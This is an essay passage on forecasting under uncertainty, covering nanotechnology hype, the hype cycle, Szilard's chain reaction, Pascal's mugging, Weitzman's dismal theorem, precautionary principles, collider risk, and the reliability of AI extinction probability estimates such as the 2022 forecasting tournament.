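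By the broad definition, the NSF's forecast came true early. Lux Research estimated that sales of products incorporating nanotechnology passed $1 trillion in 2013. According to Time, there were 1,200 nanotechnology start-ups worldwide in 2005, and venture capitalists had invested more than $1 billion in the field during the first half of the decade. But people who had bought shares in nanotechnology companies did badly. By late 2015, shares in Harris & Harris and Arrowhead Research, two companies that had invested in nanotechnology, were trading at less than a tenth of their peaks. Invesco had closed its nanotechnology fund in 2014, after the fund trailed the S&P 500 in seven of the previous eight years.

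Nanotechnology had meanwhile become useful in chips, screens and medicines, but much of the money went to established companies such as Intel. A government deciding whether to fund basic research could reasonably care about benefits across all these industries, but an investor needed to know which companies would collect the revenue, and the trillion-dollar figure didn't show that.

### Is the hype cycle real?

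The fall in nanotechnology shares resembles part of the "hype cycle", a curve that the consultancy Gartner uses to describe new technologies. Expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb to a plateau as people find out what the technology is good for. If most technologies did this, planners could discount forecasts made near the peak and keep funding research through the trough. Many people seem to believe that most do, and *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) describes the model as a strong influence on large companies' investment decisions.

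The evidence for a regular cycle is limited. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) notes that researchers had found little experimental support for it. The paper's example, research on the light-emitting materials used in some screens, fits its explanation of the curve only in general shape.

In 2024 The Economist extended an earlier analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, tracking technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and adding its own data. Perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. Many others became common without the excitement and disappointment, and some boomed, then collapsed and never recovered. Icon Ventures summarised 20 years of Gartner's predictions and judged that they had held up "not that well".

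*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) takes the opposite view, citing a study of 151 technologies as proof that most pass through all five of Gartner's stages. In that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners*, Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen calculated rankings and similar indexes from Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. These data can't show that the curve exists, because Gartner's analysts had already placed each technology on it and the chart has no place for one that doesn't follow it. The Economist's result is more persuasive because the newspaper relied partly on the same charts and still found that most technologies did not complete the cycle, although judgements of public excitement are too vague for the one-fifth figure to be precise.

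A recent case shows how hard the curve is to use for planning. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Gartner placed generative AI past the curve's peak and descending. Less than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. Gartner could answer that the curve shows expectations, and that customers can be disappointed while sales rise, but then a technology's position on the curve is a poor guide to whether a company should invest in it.

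### When "if" disappears

Some philosophers thought nanotechnology was wasting attention as well as money. Bioethics began in the 1960s, when medicine was already ancient, but The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* points out that the ethics of nanotechnology began before much of the technology existed. Scholars were soon writing about mind-reading devices and immortality.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argued that much of this work relied on moving from something that might happen to a consequence that demands attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. For example, it is fair to say that if we could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but this is quite different from saying that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann found the same pattern in the claim that, if molecular manufacturing were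 achievable within 20 to 50 years, society must prepare for an age of abundance.

A person who drops the "if" treats the probability as 100%, so any measure that costs less than the harm it prevents looks worthwhile. But the disagreement is often about whether the probability is above the threshold probability.

Nordmann also complained that people confuse what the laws of nature allow with what humans can build. The National Research Council had found the same gap in the case for assemblers. He contrasted nanotechnology with climate change. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water if warming continued, they examined the "if" by asking whether warming would continue and whether anyone could stop it.

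The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for an unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, whether the problem is current or remote. This is a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because it is speculative. But the analysis still requires some idea of how unlikely the outcome is and how much preparation would help, and an underdetermined forecast may provide neither.

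In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) called for less speculation because it draws attention away from technologies already in use. In brain research, for example, ethicists were debating the privacy of thoughts that no device could read, while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to check the quality of promises about nanotechnology, since hardly anyone had a reason to do so. They also wanted ethicists to discuss particular technologies instead of nanotechnology in general.

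Roache and her critics disagree less than they seem to, because both weigh the benefits of speculation against its drawbacks. Writing about mind-reading takes attention from neglected work if ethicists would otherwise have studied brain stimulation, but little is lost if they would have written about something just as remote. Nordmann and Rip gave examples of neglected subjects but didn't measure how much attention speculation had taken from those subjects.

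People can also imagine a future without predicting it. In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) argues that Nordmann's criticism applies mainly to those who treat a scenario as knowledge of the future. Urueña adds that scenarios can also help people question one another's assumptions. The Colorado River analysts used their scenarios this way, to find out when a plan would fail.

### Szilard's chain reaction

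Drexler compared studies of molecular manufacturing to the calculations about nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The comparison is a serious test for Nordmann's argument, because the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard speculated correctly about chain reactions years before anyone knew how to produce one.

In 1933 Szilard, who had recently fled to England from the Nazis, realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those might set off another atom. The number of reactions would keep doubling, like the number of Drexler's replicators. He applied for a patent the following year and later persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning that the idea might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

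Szilard didn't know of any element that would behave this way. His patent described reactions in beryllium and carbon, and relied on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. Leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, and Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was considering at the time. Given the evidence in 1934, it would have been reasonable to dismiss the patent, even though its central idea turned out to be correct.

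The evidence changed in December 1938, when scientists in Germany discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard now had a specific element to study, and a laboratory could measure how many neutrons each split atom releases. A chain reaction grows if, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another atom, and dies out if fewer than one does.

Szilard asked the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, then in New York, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies by people who warn of catastrophe from AI, Fermi explained that he considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote when people may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down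 the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

They didn't have to argue for long, because by mid-March 1939 groups in New York and Paris had both shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The New York group estimated about two per atom, which made a chain reaction look just possible. They had learned more from a few weeks of laboratory work than from five years of argument about the patent.

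Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. The plan took little effort and was easy to reverse. Scientists in America and Britain agreed to it, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding if others published first. Their refusal ended the plan, because secrecy could work only if every important laboratory took part.

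Szilard's early start also achieved less than its reputation suggests. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of whether he reduced the danger. The patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German bomb project, but that may have mattered little, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee, but the committee doesn't seem to be why the American project later sped up. A forecaster can therefore identify a danger correctly and early, yet have no way to reduce it much.

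The sceptics can also learn from 1939. Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French group all thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart points out that they were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. But they left out the two methods that later worked, because they had not seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium. Smalley's argument could have the same weakness, since he ruled out only the kinds of assembler he could think of.

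Following Nordmann's advice would have done little harm in 1934, when Szilard had no element to test and governments had nothing useful to do. Following it in early 1939 would have been a mistake, because after the discovery of fission people could check the "if" within weeks. Drexler's proposals have remained far longer in a position like Szilard's in 1934, with only a few experiments on the steps that matter. Szilard's success also doesn't show how often such speculation turns out to be right, because nobody has kept a list of inventors who patented a new source of energy and were wrong.

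## Do extreme stakes lower the evidence needed?

Rabi objected to Fermi that 10% is not remote when lives are at stake, which fits the threshold formula. The €20 million moratorium on new battery sites had a threshold probability of 10% when the possible loss was €1,000 million. If the loss were €100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, the threshold would be one in a million.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI and to the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the shuttle's rockets fail. They had no large statistical trials to cite. NASA launched anyway, and seven astronauts died. The engineers should not have needed to show that the shuttle would probably explode, because waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm.

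Higher stakes can lower the probability at which a risk warrants action, but that doesn't necessarily lower the standard of evidence. To find out whether a risk is above one in a million, someone has to distinguish one in 100,000 from one in 10 million, and for an event with no past cases there may be no evidence that can do this. A lower threshold can therefore make it harder to tell whether the forecast is above or below it.

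### Pascal's mugging

The argument from stakes also leads to absurd results when someone can name any stakes they like. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue between a mugger and a fictional Blaise Pascal, who measures value in days of happy life and always maximises expected value. The mugger claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth about one happy day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 days, so he hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

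A campaigner who wants a product banned could do the same thing by imagining a worse disaster. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to block the argument, but all of them have drawbacks.

One response is to put limits on utility, the measure of how good or bad an outcome is. If nothing can be worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that without such limits there is always some gamble whose payoffs grow so fast that its expected utility is infinite, as Millner (2013) notes in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. The drawback is that losses beyond the limit no longer count. A government whose scale ends at a billion deaths would pay nothing to keep a disaster that kills a billion people from killing 8 billion. Its choices would also depend on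 where it put the limit, and evidence can't determine where that should be.

Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how it is divided. Suppose a chemical plant has 2,000 possible faults, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster this year. An inspector who considers them one at a time will ignore them all, even though together they create a risk of about one in a thousand.

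*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) describes a way to check whether it is safe to ignore events below a given probability. Suppose planners ignore earthquakes with a probability below 1% a year and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. They can repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes don't affect the decision. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the planners can't justify stopping at any particular cut-off.

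The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering a claim's probability in proportion to its stakes, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". If one person's choice decides the fate of a billion others, only about one person in a billion can be in that position. A mugger who promises ten times as much therefore becomes ten times less believable, so the larger promise gains him nothing. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty would also lead people to dismiss claims they should take seriously. Suppose an astronomer sees an asteroid that will kill all 8 billion people unless she raises the alarm. Under the penalty, she starts from a probability of one in 8 billion, and observations that favour a collision by a million to one raise it only to about one in 8,000.

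A weaker version of Hanson's idea is easier to defend. People who invent threats can make them as large as they like, so the size of an unsupported claim is some evidence that somebody made it up. This is a good reason to distrust the mugger, but it doesn't apply to an asteroid that astronomers have photographed.

### The dismal theorem

The American economist Martin Weitzman argued that enormous stakes like those the mugger invented can also come out of ordinary statistics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit to people living about two centuries later.

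Let today's consumption be 1 and future consumption, after any climate damage, be *C*. In the standard model that Weitzman used, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−η) to people in the future, where η measures their aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people who have half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have 1% of it. Weitzman wrote the growth of consumption as

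ln *C* = μ + *sZ*

Here μ is average growth, *Z* is a random shock of standard size, and *s* is the scale of the shocks, which loosely represents how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. If analysts knew *s* and the shocks followed a bell curve, extreme losses would be too rare to matter much. But they have to estimate *s* from a limited number of observations, which can tell them roughly how large ordinary shocks are but can't rule out a small chance that *s* is much larger. They therefore have to average over all the possible values of *s*, and the large values make extreme outcomes more likely.

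The averaged curve looks much like the bell curve in the middle, but it has a fat tail, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes it, because catastrophes are too rare to provide many observations.

Analysts find the expected value of an extra unit by multiplying its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. The table shows these products for three very bad outcomes, with η equal to 2 and a fat tail in which probability falls with the tenth power of the loss in ln *C*. It leaves out constants, so only the trend down each column matters.

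| Future consumption (today = 1) | Value of an extra unit | Value × fat-tail probability | Value × bell-curve probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/148 | 22,000 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 1/22,000 | 490 million | 0.05 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1/490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 23,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

Under a bell curve, increasingly bad outcomes soon add almost nothing to the expected loss, but under a fat-tailed distribution they add more and more, so the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost anything to guarantee their descendants a little consumption.

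Weitzman did not take it literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, derived from how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption; if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. The expected value is then finite, but it grows without limit as the value of avoiding destruction rises. This result, the dismal theorem, means that a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on a number nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form.

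### Replies from Nordhaus and Millner

William Nordhaus, another American economist, replied that an infinite loss requires very strong assumptions, including that utility has no lower limit. As in Pascal's mugging, a society with such a utility function would act on a tiny probability, spending $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000).

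The tail also has to be fat enough. In a simpler model, Nordhaus showed that the expected value of an extra unit is finite as long as η is less than one plus an exponent that measures how quickly the tail falls. He estimated exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5 from two datasets on past economic disasters, one covering 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. With those exponents, the expected value would be infinite only if η were above about 3.3, and Weitzman considered 2 plausible.

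This is good evidence about wars and depressions, but much weaker evidence about the end of civilisation. Countries whose economies collapsed could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid, and the data contain no case in which every country collapsed at once. Weitzman argued that we can't learn much about the extreme tail from data of this kind.

Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman had used 22 studies to estimate a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman himself called these estimates "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman had averaged the studies' upper limits instead of combining their evidence, so a small study with a very high limit counted as much as a large one with a low limit.

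His most useful reply for a policymaker is that the theorem doesn't compare any policies. If nothing can stop the very largest asteroids, the losses they would cause are the same whatever a government does, so those losses shouldn't affect how much it spends on deflecting smaller asteroids.

Millner defended the theorem against most of its critics. Some critics had argued that physics limits how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner replied that the infinite loss returns if there is any chance of reaching a temperature at which consumption falls to zero, provided η is at least 1. But he conceded that Weitzman's way of representing ignorance about *s* was not the only one. Another standard method, which picks the distribution with the greatest entropy, gives a thin tail. Two analysts who both claim to know nothing in advance can therefore disagree about whether the tail is fat.

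The criticism Millner accepted is about the choice of utility function. With some other reasonable functions the expected loss is finite, and for plausible values the extreme tail has little effect on policy. People then have to decide how much worse the end of civilisation would be than, for example, the loss of half of everyone's income. Surveys of individuals may not settle this. Millner showed that even if each person's utility has a lower limit, a society's combined welfare may not, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

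The theorem therefore doesn't mean that anyone must spend an unlimited amount. It is a good reason for analysts to show how their recommendation changes as they include worse outcomes, as Nordhaus proposed for earthquakes.

### Precautionary principles, applied to one case

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers by applying a precautionary principle instead of calculating an expected loss. According to *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004), the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether an activity will cause it, and a remedy.

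Manson mainly criticized a version of the precautionary principle that he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a remedy. But a ban could also lead to a catastrophe, so the principle forbids both the activity and the ban. Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Pascal argued that people should believe in God in case God punishes unbelievers, but God might instead punish people who believe only to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objected that strong precautionary principles lead "in no directions at all" (Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*).

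Later versions add restrictions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would have people choose the option with the best worst case, but only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
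- The options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- All the outcomes they consider are realistic.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a separate principle for catastrophes. Sunstein argued that people sometimes underrate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians delay precautions because the costs come now and the benefits much later. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires consistency, meaning that the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Among the precautions that pass, he would choose the cheapest.

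Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe that digests plastic in the sea. In one laboratory experiment, the microbe also killed plankton, which most sea life depends on. Nobody knows how likely it is to do so in the open ocean. A ban could also end in catastrophe if plastic built up until fisheries collapsed worldwide, though no experiment supports that fear. The government can allow the release, ban it, or require two years of trials in sealed tanks.

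| Version | Rule | Result for the microbe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe principle | Forbid anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe | Forbids the release and the ban |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Do not postpone cost-effective measures just because proof is incomplete | The company can't avoid trials by pointing to missing proof, but the government still has to choose a measure |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Take precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established, and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent | No release until the company shows that the microbe is safe, by some unstated standard |
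| Gardiner | If all four conditions hold, choose the option with the best worst case | No release if the country can easily do without the microbe; no answer if it can't |
| Sunstein | Take precautions against the worst case, counting the full expected loss | Trials, if they are cheap compared with that loss |
| Steel | Set a standard of evidence that does not also forbid the precaution, then take the cheapest one that meets the safety target | Trials, if the standard is harm observed in an experiment |

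Gardiner's condition about realistic outcomes excludes the imagined collapse of fisheries, but the result then depends on how much people want the microbe. A fishing town whose harbour is full of plastic may care a lot about the gains, and Gardiner's rule gives it no guidance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a broader basis for precaution, giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. The town could then consider the gains and still give the death of the plankton extra weight.

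Steel's requirement is the easiest to check, because anyone who proposes a remedy can apply their own standard of evidence to it. Mere possibility of harm counts against both the release and the ban, while a standard that requires harm observed in an experiment counts only against the release. But companies and regulators test new products far more often than they study the harm of doing without them, so a ban may pass only because nobody has studied the harm it would cause. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard of evidence is too high, the principle will not apply to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

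### When the calculation may be wrong

Pascal guessed his tiny probability, but scientists sometimes calculate one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of a catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. To get the overall probability, we also have to allow for a flaw in the argument:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

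Here *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report gives the risk as one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

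A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the same scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts can also make serious mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

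Particle colliders are the main example in *Probing the Improbable*. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, critics feared that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and physicists used this to calculate that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

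The safety argument did have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Correcting for this did not reveal a greater danger, and they put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was that it would create a black hole. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment:

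P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

But nobody had a good argument for a higher figure either. If the safety argument fails, there is no base rate or tested theory to replace it, so a physicist who then says one in a billion and a critic who says 1% are both guessing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on this collider. The formula is a good reason to distrust a figure like that, but it doesn't provide a replacement.

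Adding independent arguments is more useful. In a 2008 study, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that black holes from the collider would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays without harm. If that was wrong too, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They were not fully independent, since the same two physicists made them all, but together they were much stronger than any one of them.

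### When unknown effects cancel

If any argument for safety can be wrong, someone could use the formula to forbid almost anything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. The expected losses from dropping it and holding it therefore balance, and people can ignore them.

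*Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, examines when this kind of reply works. In simple cases, we have no reason to expect the unknown effects of one choice to be better or worse than those of the other. Helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver, change when the driver's next child is conceived, and so lead to the birth of a tyrant. Not helping could also lead to a tyrant's birth, so we can treat the effects as cancelling. In complex cases, we have specific reasons to expect important effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. A charity that saves children's lives may increase the population, or may reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good.

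*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tests this distinction with a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint, arguing that everyday acts have a minute chance of affecting humanity's whole future. Refusing could affect the future too, so the argument doesn't favor buying the pint unless the stranger can explain why that is more likely to help. The fear that a collider would produce strange matter was different because physicists had described how this might happen, and nobody had described a comparable way for an unused collider to destroy the Earth.

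The microbe could become a complex case. Suppose a new study finds that plastic particles also kill plankton, at concentrations the oceans may reach within 50 years. The government would then have evidence that either releasing the microbe or banning it could lead to catastrophe. It can test whether the two dangers cancel by adding a small benefit to one option. If they did cancel, a saving of €1 million should be enough to settle the choice, just as a minor convenience is enough to decide whether to drop a pencil. Hardly anyone would choose between two threats to the world's oceans on that basis. Learning that a collapse would kill twice as many people wouldn't help either, because both dangers would grow equally. The tank trials could help, since they might show that one danger is much more likely than the other.

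## Are probabilities of AI catastrophe good enough for public policy?

People who want governments to restrict AI often cite the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a restrictive treaty, cites estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

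With probabilities that high and stakes that large, the threshold formula can justify very costly measures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts, or to companies using them for their own decisions. But a government has to explain why it restricts people, and they think no forecaster can supply that explanation.

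### Nothing to count and nothing to calculate

To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, forecasters have looked for a reference class in animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate the main unknowns, which are whether people will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. A forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave the euro could at least count failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI much less like any past event.

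There is also no tested theory for calculating these probabilities. Some forecasters assume that a human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and estimate when computers will provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid forecasts. Even if the assumptions are correct, they concern when such an AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

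*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes pathways to disaster in detail but gives no probability for them, so anyone who wants one has to supply it, along with the evidence for it. The paper does show how to combine the figures. If the probability of a catastrophe is 5%, and one in ten catastrophes would end in extinction or a permanent loss of human control, the probability of either outcome through a catastrophe is 0.5%. The total would be higher because people could also lose control gradually, without a catastrophe.

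Forecasters often don't distinguish between different kinds of AI disaster. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, may refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating them. Two people who give estimates of 5% and 0.5% may therefore have different events in mind and agree on how likely each one is.

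### The 2022 extinction tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect expert judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, explained their reasoning, and tried to persuade one another. Because forecasters can't be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers tested bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' answers.

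The table gives the estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them.

| Position within the group | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group gave this or less | 0.25% | Close to 0 |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter of the group gave this or more | 12% | 1% |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians differ eightfold, and the high estimates among the experts are at least 100 times the low estimates among the superforecasters. The two groups were much closer on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

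Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this deadlock puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians should. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried the others were. Underdetermination could also explain part of the deadlock, since honest people who start with different models can still disagree after hearing the same evidence.

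The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long campaigned on extinction risks. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this kind of selection inflates the estimates, because people who think AI could end the world are more likely to study the question. They have a point, but we can't work out from the selection alone how far to lower the estimates.

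The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Experts who had already thought about the numbers would probably have changed their answers less, but the tournament didn't test them this way.

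titotal also describes a mistake that looks like modesty. Someone who knows nothing about the supervolcano under Yellowstone might put the chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years at 5%, because 99% confidence that it won't happen sounds arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Not knowing much about a risk is no reason to give it a probability of several percent.

### A hundred million forecasts

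When forecasters disagree, a government would normally trust the ones with the best record. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began, that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster could vastly overestimate rare risks and still have an excellent record.

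They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. The true probabilities of the events F and G forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. Someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it doesn't.

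Let ε be G's minimum, which is 0.01. F and G disagree about only a share ε of events, or one in a hundred. On those events, F's expected advantage is also roughly ε. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore about

ε × ε = ε² = 0.0001

Luck affects the scores much more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the random error in an average of *N* scores is about √(0.1/*N*). After a million forecasts, this error is about 0.0003, three times F's advantage. After a hundred million, it is about 0.00003, so F will probably be ahead. The number of forecasts needed to reveal F's advantage grows as 1/ε⁴. Under the Brier score, F's advantage is only about ε³, so the number grows as 1/ε⁶ and reaches a trillion.

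This rough calculation leaves out constants. Including them raises the first figure to about two billion, so the point is sound for this pair of forecasters. But it depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events, which means one of them may get harder questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99% where they agree, and most of the luck would cancel out. F would then need about 100,000 questions to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead under either score, which is still far more than anyone answers.

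The assumption that the probabilities are spread evenly matters too. Suppose the organisers asked only about independent one-in-a-million risks. G would say 1% every time and should expect three disasters in 300 questions. If none happened, G would look suspect, because if the 1% estimates were right, the chance of no disasters would be only 5%. So overestimates of rare risks can be detected in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor say. It is harder to find 300 questions similar enough to extinction by AI that an error on them would count against a forecaster, which is the reference class problem again.

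The calculation also can't show that the estimates are too high, only that a forecaster's record might not reveal it if they were. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect inflation for a separate reason. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so choosing a number from the upper part of one's range is safer.

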